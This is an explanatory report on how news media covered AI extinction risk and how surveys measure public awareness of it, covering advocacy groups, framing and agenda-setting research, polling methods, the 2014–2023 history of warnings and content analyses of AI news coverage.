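# News coverage of AI safety campaigning and public awareness of AI extinction risk

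## Measuring news attention and public awareness

Existential risk from AI is the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. The people who worry about it mostly worry about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual work, and they point out that nobody has a proven method of controlling it. Experts disagree widely about how likely the catastrophe is. A small group of organisations has tried for years to warn the public, but for most of that time the news media reported constantly on AI and seldom on the warning. Judging how much that mattered requires records of what news organisations published and surveys of what people knew and feared. Everyday words such as "coverage" and "concern" can each refer to several different things, and one of those things can rise while another falls.

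AI safety advocacy, the organised effort to persuade the public or lawmakers to act against severe risks from advanced AI, comes largely from a few non-profits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, began in 2000 to speed up the development of smarter-than-human AI. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky soon concluded that such a system might not share human values. MIRI then spent most of two decades on technical research into that problem, and since 2023 it has put much of its effort into telling a general audience that AI development should stop until the problem is solved. The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, funds research and advocates policy, and its *Our mission* covers nuclear war as well as AI. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) does research and trains researchers, and its *About us* also lists raising public awareness. Joep Meindertsma put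 his job on hold to start PauseAI, a volunteer protest movement, in Utrecht in May 2023, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. Its members want to pause the most advanced AI development until someone can show that it is safe. ControlAI campaigns to prohibit superintelligence, largely by briefing lawmakers, and also helps journalists and online creators cover the subject.

### What "attention" can mean

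People who complain that the mainstream media (national newspapers, broadcasters and news agencies with a general audience) ignored AI risk could be talking about the volume of coverage, its prominence, its framing or the choice of people to quote. Suppose a researcher leaves an AI company and warns in public that its next model could escape human control. Forty newspapers may run the story, which is high volume, but all of them may put it deep inside the business section, which is low prominence. Their reporters may frame it commercially, as one more move in a contest for talent, and treat the danger as background. They may also quote the company's chief executive and a stock analyst but nobody who shares the researcher's fear.

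Researchers measure the volume and prominence of news coverage by content analysis, in which they code many news items by fixed rules and count what the items contain. Volume is easy to count, but prominence needs a rule. *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), by the journalism scholars McCombs and Shaw, provides an early and widely copied one. It classed a television story as "major" if it ran for 45 seconds or more or was among the three lead stories. A newspaper story qualified if it led the front page, or ran under a three-column headline on any page and gave at least a third of its length to politics. In *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, McCombs later described such features as cues from which readers and viewers learn how much importance to attach to a topic.

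Framing and quotation are harder to code because they require judgement. The political communication scholar Entman (1993), in *Framing*, complained that coders often add up positive and negative statements as if each had equal weight, and so misrepresent what most of the audience picks up. Searching an archive for "AI" and "extinction" has the same problem, because one sentence near the bottom of a story about share prices counts as much as a front-page investigation. Entman also lists the choice of sources among the signs of a frame, along with keywords, stock phrases and images. Framing and quotation therefore overlap, but a reporter can write a story wholly about danger and still quote only people who sell AI.

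### Agenda-setting and framing

The usual reason for caring about volume and prominence is agenda-setting, the idea that coverage influences which issues people think about, whatever they conclude. The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote in 1963, in a line that McCombs and Shaw quote, that the press may seldom succeed in changing opinions but is "stunningly successful" in choosing the subjects its readers think about.

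McCombs and Shaw tested the remark during the 1968 US presidential campaign. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the key issues, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over roughly the same weeks, they coded the nine newspapers, magazines and television bulletins that supplied almost all the town's political news. The correlation between the emphasis that major news items gave to the main issues and the emphasis that voters gave to them was 0.967, where 1 would be a perfect match. They also checked whether voters who leaned towards one candidate were simply absorbing news about their own side. In 18 of 24 comparisons, these voters' priorities matched the news as a whole better than the news about their favourite.

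The 0.967 correlation is less decisive than it looks. The study's tables name only five main issues, so the coefficient appears to rest on very few points. Minor items correlated with voters' priorities just as closely (0.979), so the Chapel Hill study cannot separate the effect of prominence from that of volume. McCombs and Shaw also concede that a correlation does not prove influence. Editors and voters might both have been reacting to the same events. McCombs and Shaw answered that voters had hardly any way to follow national politics except through the media. That answer only partly applies to AI. People who use a chatbot at work can form a view about jobs from their own experience. But nobody has first-hand experience of human extinction, so on that subject people depend on others, including film-makers, podcasters and friends as well as reporters.

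Framing is how a story presents a topic once it is in the news. To frame, in Entman's definition, is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", in a way that promotes a particular reading. A full frame defines a problem, names a cause, passes a moral judgement and recommends a remedy. If a reporter frames AI as a race between countries, the problem is falling behind, the cause might be slow permits or cautious regulators, the judgement falls on whoever is holding the country back, and the remedy is to build faster. A reporter who frames the same week's events as a loss of control arrives at nearly the opposite remedy without disputing any of the facts.

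Entman illustrates the power of framing with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They described a disease that would kill 600 people and asked participants to choose between a certain result and a gamble. When the certain option was described as 200 people being saved, 72 percent chose it. When it was described as 400 people dying, which is the same outcome, 22 percent did. News audiences are less captive than experimental subjects, and Entman warns that a frame in a text may not influence readers, who bring fixed ideas of their own.

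He also describes how a frame can sustain itself. Before the 1991 Gulf War, American political leaders argued about whether to fight Iraq soon or try sanctions first. Hardly any argued for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so by ordinary journalistic standards it was not newsworthy. Without publicity, negotiation gained few supporters, so politicians faced no pressure to take it up. A proposal to halt AI development could fall into the same loop whenever no leading politician backs it.

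Entman uses "salience" to mean how noticeable a piece of information is in a text. In opinion research, and in the rest of this report, it means how high a person ranks an issue against others, for example when choosing how to vote.

### One respondent, four questions

Surveys about AI extinction risk measure at least four things: unprompted awareness, prompted concern, estimated likelihood and salience. For example, the risk has low salience for a respondent who has seen a headline or two about AI wiping out humanity and has not thought about them since.

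Unprompted awareness is the share of people who name AI as a possible cause of human extinction when the question does not mention it. The Existential Risk Observatory, which believes wider awareness helps reduce the risk, asks people to list three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, starting with the most probable. It counts people as aware if any of their answers is AI or something close to it ("robots" and "computers" count, "technology" does not). Because people can give only three answers, the question picks up only what comes to mind first. Someone who has heard of the risk from AI but lists nuclear war, climate change and a new virus is counted as unaware. Elsey and Moss (2024) put a nearly identical question to adults in Britain in *British public perception of existential risks*, and suggest that some people may also think of AI but leave it out for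 fear of looking silly.

Next, the polling firm YouGov asks Ruth a question that begins "How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility" and goes on to AI causing the end of the human race. She ticks "somewhat concerned", so she now counts as worried. Her answer is an example of prompted concern.

A third pollster asks how likely AI is to cause human extinction within 50 years. Rethink Priorities, a think tank that does polling, has used such a question, with a second version for the next 10 years, because without a time limit some respondents may picture the very distant future. Ruth answers "only slightly likely", so this pollster counts her as a doubter. The last pollster measures salience, for which McCombs and Shaw's interviewers had a good open question. They asked people to name the two or three main things the government should concentrate on doing something about. Ruth names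 food prices, hospital waiting times and rents, so this pollster counts her as indifferent to AI.

Her four answers are consistent. She had not been thinking about AI, she would hate for it to end the world, she rather doubts that it will, and other issues matter more to her when she votes. But a journalist who had only one of these answers could honestly report that the public is unaware, worried, sceptical or uninterested, depending on which answer it was.

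The order of the questions also matters. Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, warns in its guide *Writing Survey Questions* that when closed questions on a topic come before an open one, people are much more likely to mention ideas from the earlier questions. If Ruth had answered YouGov's question first, she might well have listed AI and been counted as aware.

Some pollsters use a format between the open list and the direct question. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), respondents chose up to three likely causes of extinction from a list. Recognising an answer is easier than recalling one. After the 2008 US presidential election, Pew Research Center found that 35 percent of people volunteered the economy as the issue that had mattered most to their vote, while 58 percent chose it when they saw it among five options. As Elsey and Moss observe, a list also shows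 respondents that the answers on it are acceptable, so they need not worry about looking foolish. But it may suggest an idea that the respondent never had, and it leaves out causes the pollster did not think of. Neither kind of list shows how probable respondents consider the risks they name, since a person can put AI among the three most likely causes of extinction while thinking all three extremely unlikely.

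### The trouble with "concerned"

YouGov's wording is ambiguous in a way that affects much of the polling on this subject. Rethink Priorities pointed out that respondents could take the question to be about how probable extinction is, how bad it would be, how anxious they feel, or some mixture of these. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand can reasonably answer "very concerned" because the loss would be total, while someone who thinks extinction is likely but centuries off may answer "not very". A large share of concerned respondents therefore does not mean that many people expect extinction or feel very anxious about it.

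Rethink Priorities tried to separate the meanings by asking separately about likelihood and about worry in daily life. This is an imperfect improvement, because the question on daily worry covered the negative effects of AI in general, which would include losing a job to it. The group also raised the problem of pseudo-opinions, which are answers people make up on the spot about something they have never considered. With a subject this unfamiliar, some of the fear or calm recorded in a poll may have formed only when respondents read the question.

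### Who answers

For a probability sample, pollsters draw addresses or telephone numbers at random from a list that covers most of the population, so that each has a known chance of selection. People volunteer for an opt-in panel through advertisements or websites that offer rewards, and the pollster usually weights their answers to match the population. YouGov builds its samples from an opt-in panel, as the political science site Good Authority notes in *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson*. The Existential Risk Observatory and Rethink Priorities have recruited respondents through Prolific, another online pool.

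Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) compared three probability panels and three opt-in samples with official benchmarks on 28 subjects. The average error was 2.6 percentage points for the probability panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples. According to Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024), opt-in polls can be about as accurate as other polls on elections, but they are less accurate on rare attitudes because some participants rush through to collect the reward. In one opt-in sample, 12 percent of adults under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

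The margin of error describes the range in which a result would probably fall if the pollster had interviewed everyone. *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), explains that pollsters normally set it so that the range contains the true figure in 95 surveys out of 100. For a simple random sample of *n* people and a true share *p*, the margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If the share is one half, that is about 3 percentage points either way with 1,000 people, and nearly 6 with 300, the size of the Existential Risk Observatory's sample. The formula covers only random sampling error, so it leaves out errors caused by a badly worded question, and it does not apply to opt-in samples.

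Since about 2025, AI-generated responses have been a newer problem for online surveys. The pollster Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, cites two studies that found them in 4.4 and 6 percent of cases on Prolific, and the researchers who reported the lower figure consider it a minimum. This is a nuisance for most surveys, but it could be worse for one that counts how many people think of AI unprompted, because a chatbot answering questions about human extinction might be rather likely to mention AI.

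Comparisons over time avoid some of these problems. If a panel leans the same way every year, the lean largely cancels out, provided the pollster keeps the wording and order of the questions the same. Few pollsters have done so for long, and Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) describes comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI as rare. The Existential Risk Observatory has asked the same question on the same platform since December 2022. It calls the method rough and trusts the direction of the trend more than any single percentage. That seems right as long as the same kinds of respondents are answering, but AI-written responses put that assumption in doubt.

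## Until 2023: from a cause that avoided publicity to the front page

When the Existential Risk Observatory first measured unprompted awareness, in December 2022, few of the people most worried about extinction from AI had ever tried to raise it. They had spent their time on research and on private conversations with AI developers, donors and officials, and many of them thought even the conversations premature. The predominant view in the field, as Freitas-Groff described it in *Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence* (2017), was that only research was useful for the time being and that outreach even to elites should wait. A critical article from 2026, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, describes the exclusion of the public as deliberate. (Transformer is an online publication about AI, and "normies" are people outside the field.)

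### Reasons for keeping quiet

One reason advocates avoided publicity was that they had nothing to ask for. Nobody knew how to program an AI to be safe, so even a sympathetic legislator could have done little. Freitas-Groff heard the argument that working on AI safety then was like working on climate change in 1900, but thought it too pessimistic because governments could already encourage the main developers to coordinate, or regulate autonomous weapons, and the institutions they built to do so would be useful later.

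In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) considered the demand simply to go slower, which requires less knowledge. Regulators who barely understand an industry slow it down all the time, usually by accident, and public dislike has held back genetic engineering although few people know how it works. This is a fair answer for anyone who mainly wants time. It is less useful to someone who wants governments to promote a particular line of safety research because, as Grace grants, speeding up something specific may well require understanding it.

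Advocates also feared starting a race. Warning people that AI could become powerful enough to end humanity also tells them how powerful it could become, and a listener might dismiss the danger and found a company. Transformer concedes that this fear was not paranoid, since *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. Private persuasion carried the same risk, because keeping reporters out did not keep out future competitors. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a closed meeting on AI safety in San Juan. The list of participants in its *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) includes Elon Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever, who both helped to found OpenAI that December, though the meeting may not have influenced them.

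A second worry about races was that public pressure would restrain only careful developers, so that careless ones, perhaps in another country, would get there first. Grace answered with a simple game. Two players each decide whether to build. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's 10 units. In this ordinary arms race, each player should build whatever the other does. Now suppose that any building at all also brings a probability *d* of destroying everything that both players own:

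- If the other player holds back, building is worth 9 − 20*d* on average, and holding back is worth 0.
- If the other player builds, building is worth −1 − 10*d*, and holding back is worth −10.

Grace sets *d* at one half. Building alone then yields −1 and building together yields −6, so each player does best by copying the other. With the same payoffs, a player should always build if *d* is below 0.45 and never build if it is above 0.9. Grace acknowledges that the numbers are invented, and real governments may disagree about *d*. But the game shows that a warning could prevent a race if it convinced both sides, though if it convinced only one, the other might build anyway.

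Many advocates had friends at AI companies and hoped to influence them. Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, was among those who worried that spreading fear would alienate the leading laboratories. The researcher Steven Byrnes predicted that AI developers would come to see safety advocates as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". Grace replied that AI developers do not want to die either, and that the median researcher in surveys put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10 percent. Grace added that people outside this social circle had no such friendships to protect. In a survey that Transformer quotes, the researcher Daniel Filan compared the AI companies to oil companies. If the three biggest oil companies had all been founded by people terribly worried about climate change, he remarked, "you might think that something was going wrong".

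Politicisation worried advocates partly because it would be hard to undo. If one party's leader took up the cause, the other party's voters might immediately reject it. Freitas-Groff doubted that polarisation was inevitable and associated it with confrontational outreach. Later critics argued that staying quiet would not keep the issue out of politics. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that the constituencies that get involved will shape the result. According to Transformer, industry lobbyists, populist politicians and radicalised individuals have taken the place that advocates left empty. The commentator Anton Leicht still opposes a popular movement. He thinks the field's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run campaign could lose both.

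Publicity might also attract money and attention to the wrong work. If it brought in ten times as many applicants for safety grants but only twice as many good ones, the few people who can tell them apart might fund fewer good projects than before. Public worry can also shift to the wrong issues. Leicht fears that a movement that campaigns on data centres and child safety to attract supporters will end up dropping extinction from its demands. Transformer replies that warnings about extinction may not get a hearing at all without such allies.

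Finally, some advocates thought the argument was too difficult for most people. Grace had explained it to Uber drivers, a therapist and a make-up artist, and recalled no trouble doing so. The make-up artist was already worried and spoke about it at length. This is weak evidence, since people who agree with a stranger about AI may not think about it again for a year. But the advocates who thought most people wouldn't understand had hardly tested their view either.

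### Famous names and a mild letter, 2014–2015

A few academics did talk to the press. In 2012 the astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Some tabloids called it the centre for Terminator studies, according to Nerlich's *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (2023), a University of Nottingham blog post surveying British coverage.

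Celebrities did much to increase coverage in 2014. In May the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned in *The Independent* that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake in history". A Johnny Depp film about AI prompted their article, *Stephen Hawking: 'Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence'* (2014), and the newspaper put Hawking's name in the headline. *Superintelligence* appeared the same year and became a *New York Times* best-seller, which is unusual for a dense work of philosophy. Musk recommended it on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes".

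That December Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He expected it to redesign itself faster and faster until humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* explains that he was answering a question about the new software that helped him speak. No discovery or report that week had prompted the warning. For balance the BBC quoted the inventor of a chatbot, who thought humans would remain in charge for "a decently long time", but it quoted nobody who worked on the safety problem.

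The Future of Life Institute then held a meeting in San Juan in January 2015. No journalists attended, and the organisers promised participants that nobody would share their remarks without permission. Soon afterwards the institute published an open letter recommending research on making AI "robust and beneficial". In the institute's *January 2015 Newsletter*, Galef (2015) listed more than a dozen outlets that covered the letter, including the BBC, the *Financial Times* and *Wired*.

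The list also includes *Popular Science*, whose article *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) accused the BBC and the technology site CNET of putting frightening headlines on a dry document without interviewing anyone who had worked on it. Reporters had instead reused old quotations from Musk and Hawking. Bart Selman, a computer scientist who had contributed to the letter, said that he and his colleagues had hoped to calm the press down, and that superintelligence was "not that big of a worry for us". Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the institute, was alarmed that reporters wrote about almost nothing else. Then Musk gave the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial and talked about disasters from which civilisation might not recover. *Popular Science* added a note admitting that it had underplayed the institute's interest in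 superintelligence. The headlines misrepresented the letter, but they were closer to the views of some of the people behind it.

Most AI researchers who spoke up were dismissive. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a long profile of Bostrom for *The New Yorker*, Khatchadourian (2015) quoted one who compared the worry to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. AI systems at the time could barely guide a robot to open a door. Khatchadourian also noted that the dispute took place on blogs and in the popular press rather than in peer-reviewed journals, and that both sides were caricatured there. The episode is unlikely to have encouraged advocates who already distrusted publicity.

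Nerlich's count suggests how little coverage there was. On 8 June 2023 Nerlich searched the news database Nexis for "'existential risk' AND AI OR 'artificial intelligence'" and found over 2,000 English-language items since 2005, with a marked rise from about 2017. About 200 came from British newspapers, the earliest a 2007 article about a television series on the future. That is roughly one article a month over 16 years for the whole British press. But the search terms missed a good deal. The BBC's report on Hawking contains "existential threat" but not "existential risk", so a newspaper article in the same words would not have counted. On the other hand, an article with one passing mention counted as much as a long investigation.

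Between 2016 and 2022, most of the British stories Nerlich found followed remarks by Musk, expert reports or new books. In 2020 *The Guardian* introduced Toby Ord, who had written one of the books, as "one of a tiny number of academics" who assessed existential risks.

### 2023, month by month

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Readers could now try the technology themselves, and reporters no longer needed a film to illustrate it. ChatGPT also weakened the case for silence, because companies were now racing openly. Nerlich, who follows science news professionally, had known the word "alignment" only from car tyres before drafting the June 2023 post, but was seeing it everywhere by the end. In AI, it means making a system's goals match human values. Editors rarely explain why they run a story, but each of the 2023 warnings seems to have offered them something that the 2015 letter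 had not.

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had kept reporters out of its meeting eight years earlier, published a new open letter. The signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The *Financial Times* counted more than a thousand eminent people from universities, politics and the technology industry among them. Musk's signature alone guaranteed some coverage, and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, signed too. The letter also contained a specific demand, with a time limit, that affected a product millions of people had just started using, so reporters could ask companies whether they would comply.

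Yudkowsky did not sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. A week later, also in March, he argued in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide halt, which governments should be willing to enforce by bombing rogue data centres. If somebody built a too-powerful AI under present conditions, he expected the death of "every single member of the human species and all biological life on Earth". Much of the article's news value came from its bluntness, since academics usually qualify such claims and a general-interest magazine had printed this one without softening it. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) dates the institute's "new wave of public outreach" from the article and judges that it had a big impact. MIRI is not a neutral judge, but the article had a traceable effect on John Sherman, a television and video producer in Baltimore. He told Transformer that he had known nothing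 about AI until a couple of years earlier. He came across the article and now runs a non-profit that explains extinction risk to general audiences.

In March, the day after the article appeared, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about Yudkowsky's prediction at the daily White House briefing. Her answer was vague, but this hardly mattered for coverage, because political reporters can write about what an administration says on a subject without deciding whether the subject deserves attention. Entman had described how journalists neglect a position that no leading politician defends, and a question at a White House briefing is one of the few ways a reporter can counter that neglect.

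In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies most modern AI, left Google and began to warn in public about the technology's existential risk. *The Independent* reported it on 2 May. Hinton was an AI researcher, so critics could not object to him on the grounds they had used against Hawking and Musk, and he had given up a job to speak freely. He was also easy to introduce, since journalists had long called him a godfather of AI.

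On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement of 22 words. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of academics and executives signed, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *Q&A* (2023) gives two reasons for the brevity. The signatories did not necessarily agree about what the threat would look like or how to stop it, and the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, thought that a long list of proposals would dilute the message. The short text suited newspapers because they could print it whole. They were probably attracted even more by the oddity of executives warning of extinction from a product they were selling. But the statement contained no proposal that reporters could follow through a legislature once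 they had covered the warning.

By June 2023 British newspapers were reporting that an adviser to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, thought AI could be powerful enough to kill many humans within two years. A headline in *The Times* announced that the United States would join a summit "to rein in 'existential' AI risk". Sunak held it at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Ministers from the United States and China attended, as did Musk and the leading AI companies, and 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that acknowledged the potential for catastrophic harm. Editors know a summit's date, place and powerful guests months in advance, so they can send political correspondents, including those with no previous interest in AI risk. In *Big bang, low bar*, Huw Price remarked on the "surprising tables" that the subject had reached, including those of the White House and 10 Downing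 Street.

### The objection that extinction talk distracts

As coverage grew, more people complained that it drew attention away from those whom AI was already harming. Some experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) had already said that vivid stories about superintelligence might distract from pressing issues. In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The linguist Emily Bender compared the signatories of the one-sentence statement to villains in *Scooby-Doo* who pretend to be monsters. She said "AI bros" were using the monster to distract from data theft, bias, wasted energy and polluted information.

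Price's answer to *Nature*, given in his title, is that the bigger the possible bang, the lower the probability at which people should start paying attention. On this view, calling extinction speculative does not justify ignoring it. His argument supports paying attention to extinction risk, but it does not show that doing so leaves attention for other topics. *Nature* and Bender argued that talk of extinction reduces attention to present harms, a causal claim that researchers can examine.

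*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, challenges the causal claim step by step. It argues that ChatGPT caused the investment and the investment caused the worry, a simpler explanation than the critics' view that extinction talk feeds hype and investment. It also asks why more investment would necessarily stop anyone from dealing with present harms. It accepts that executives can distract from those harms when they resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves, but questions whether extinction talk made them so prominent.

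Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim on readers in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments through Prolific between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans, then 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, then 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines with opening lines about existential threats from AI, a second read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the result. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

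The table gives the estimated effects of reading the existential headlines. The numbers in brackets are *p*-values adjusted for the large number of tests. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

| Rating (scale) | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (<0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
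| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (<0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The existential headlines made readers somewhat more inclined to think AI capable of catastrophe. Most ratings for immediate harm also rose slightly, though they should have fallen if the critics were right. The exception is a drop of 0.42 points in Study 2, which is just short of statistical significance. Study 3 deserves more weight because it was larger and its participants rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. Going by its unadjusted *p*-value, the true effect in Study 3 is probably between about −0.2 and +0.4, which would rule out a drop as large as the one in Study 2.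 All groups in Study 3 thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

This is good evidence that readers can worry about both, at least straight after reading five headlines. It is weaker evidence about the effects of months of coverage, and weaker still about institutions, because a front page has one lead story and a parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Testing that on the press would require counting what newspapers printed about bias, fraud and surveillance before and after the spring of 2023.

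## What studies of newspapers found about AI coverage

Media researchers began counting AI articles well before 2023, but seldom to study coverage of extinction risk. Most wanted to know whose opinions reporters printed or whether they exaggerated what the technology could do. Most of the evidence on whether newspapers neglected extinction risk therefore comes from research on other questions, and some of the coding schemes had no category for it. Still, the counts consistently show that reporters quoted company sources more often than any other kind and that existential risk made up a small part of AI news.

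### Before ChatGPT

In *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) searched *USA Today*, *The New York Times*, the *Los Angeles Times*, the *New York Post* and *The Washington Post* for "artificial intelligence" from January 2009 to September 2018. They drew a random sample of 399 articles, in proportion to each newspaper's and each year's output, and three graduate students coded it. Well over half of the articles came from *The New York Times*. The main topic was business and the economy in 143 of the sampled articles and science and technology in 96. It was "threats" in 34, or 8.5 percent, but that label could cover more than threats to human survival.

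The students also rated how specifically each article discussed risks and benefits. Job losses, privacy and misuse scored higher than any benefit, while the threat to human existence scored low. Readers who saw extinction mentioned in those years probably found a vague sentence or two, with no explanation of how it might happen.

People from companies appeared as sources in 64.7 percent of the articles, scientists in 29.1 percent and other experts in 23.6 percent. The coding scheme also had categories for politicians, celebrities and ordinary people, but none for campaigners.

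British coverage looked similar. *An Industry-Led Debate*, by Brennen and Nielsen, examined eight months of reporting in six mainstream outlets, 760 articles in all according to Silicon Republic's *Should we believe the hype?* Nearly 60 percent of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives, from running shoes to sex robots, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018). The press release also attributes a third of the articles to industry sources, but Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* applies that figure to individual sources, which fits the original abstract better. On either reading, industry supplied nearly twice as many sources as academia.

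The British figure of a third and the American figure of 64.7 percent aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of sources and the second is a share of articles. If an article quotes one executive and two professors, the British method counts one industry source out of three, while Chuan and Tsai's method counts it as an article with a company source.

Elon Musk appeared in 12 percent of the British articles. He ran technology companies and was also one of the best-known people warning about AI, so coverage with a large share of industry sources could still include warnings. That large share does suggest that people in the industry could get a warning printed more easily than others.

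In *The news framing of artificial intelligence* (2022), Nguyen and Hekman used software to analyse 3,098 articles published between January 2010 and May 2021 in *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* and the technology publications *Wired* and *Gizmodo*. The software grouped articles with similar vocabulary into 14 frames. The largest were robots in culture (691 articles) and research (564). Articles about governing AI rose from 2 in 2012 to 84 in 2019. A second program searched for words connected with four risks: biased data, surveillance, cybercrime and cyberwar, and false information. When two researchers checked 210 articles by hand, they agreed with the software about 90 percent of the time.

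More than half of the articles mentioned at least one of the four risks. Data bias appeared in 931 and surveillance in 756, and the tone of AI reporting became more negative over the decade. The press was covering the dangers of AI in general, but extinction was not one of the four risks. An article about a superintelligence escaping human control would therefore have counted as mentioning no risk unless it also mentioned something like privacy or hacking.

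*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined newspaper coverage of AI from July 2021 to June 2022, a period that ended months before ChatGPT's release. Three graduate students coded 208 articles from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* that mentioned AI in the title or first paragraph. Of these, 46 percent presented AI's benefits as outweighing its drawbacks, and 37 percent presented the reverse. By far the most common complaint, made in over half of the articles, was that AI did not work very well. Only five articles mentioned massive job losses, and only "a few" mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. The word "superintelligence" hardly appeared, and writers who used it usually criticised the idea as unrealistic.

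### After ChatGPT

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared AI coverage in the six months before ChatGPT's release with coverage in the six months after it, using 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News, the *Daily Mail* and *The Times of India*. A program labelled each sentence about AI with the kinds of situation it described, such as someone giving a warning or something being at risk. The researchers then picked out the labels related to danger, a broad group that included deception, weapons and crime.

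The share of articles with at least one danger label rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent. The labels don't show whether an AI system threatens people or protects them, so two annotators read 400 of the sentences, half from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35 percent of the earlier sentences and 64 percent of the later ones. The other found this in 31 and 67.5 percent.

Much of the increase came from coverage of specific abuses, such as email fraud and cheating in exams. The share of sentences about very broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, from 13 to 28 percent by one annotator's count and from 16 to 30.5 percent by the other's. Some of these sentences may have been about extinction, but the category does not separate them. The articles end on 31 May 2023, the day after the one-sentence statement on extinction, so they include coverage of the March call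 for a pause but almost none of the reporting that followed the statement.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) comes closest to a direct count of extinction coverage. The researchers gathered 42,853 English-language articles that 168 news outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, identified 16,312 articles that reported some negative effect of AI, summarised each effect in a sentence and sorted the sentences into categories. The researchers had developed the categories by coding 1,060 such sentences themselves, starting from an existing list of risks that had no category for existential ones.

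The table gives the share of the 16,312 articles in each of the six categories that they analysed. One article could belong to several.

| Category | Examples | Share of articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | job losses, election manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | privacy, discrimination, copyright | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | over-reliance on AI, harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | child abuse material, hate speech | 8.3% |
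| Existential | extinction, loss of control over AI | 7.2% |
| Environmental | use of energy and water | 1.9% |

Existential risk ranked fifth of six categories, though the researchers left out several others, including AI governance, because GPT-4o was bad at recognising them. It was better at recognising existential risk, finding 95 percent of the sentences that the human coders had put in that category. But a quarter of the sentences it put there belonged elsewhere, so 7.2 percent is probably somewhat too high. The instructions printed in the paper define existential threats as unequal access to AI, apparently a copying error from the entry on ethics. GPT-4o seems to have relied on the category's name instead, since it could hardly have found 95 percent of the sentences using that definition.

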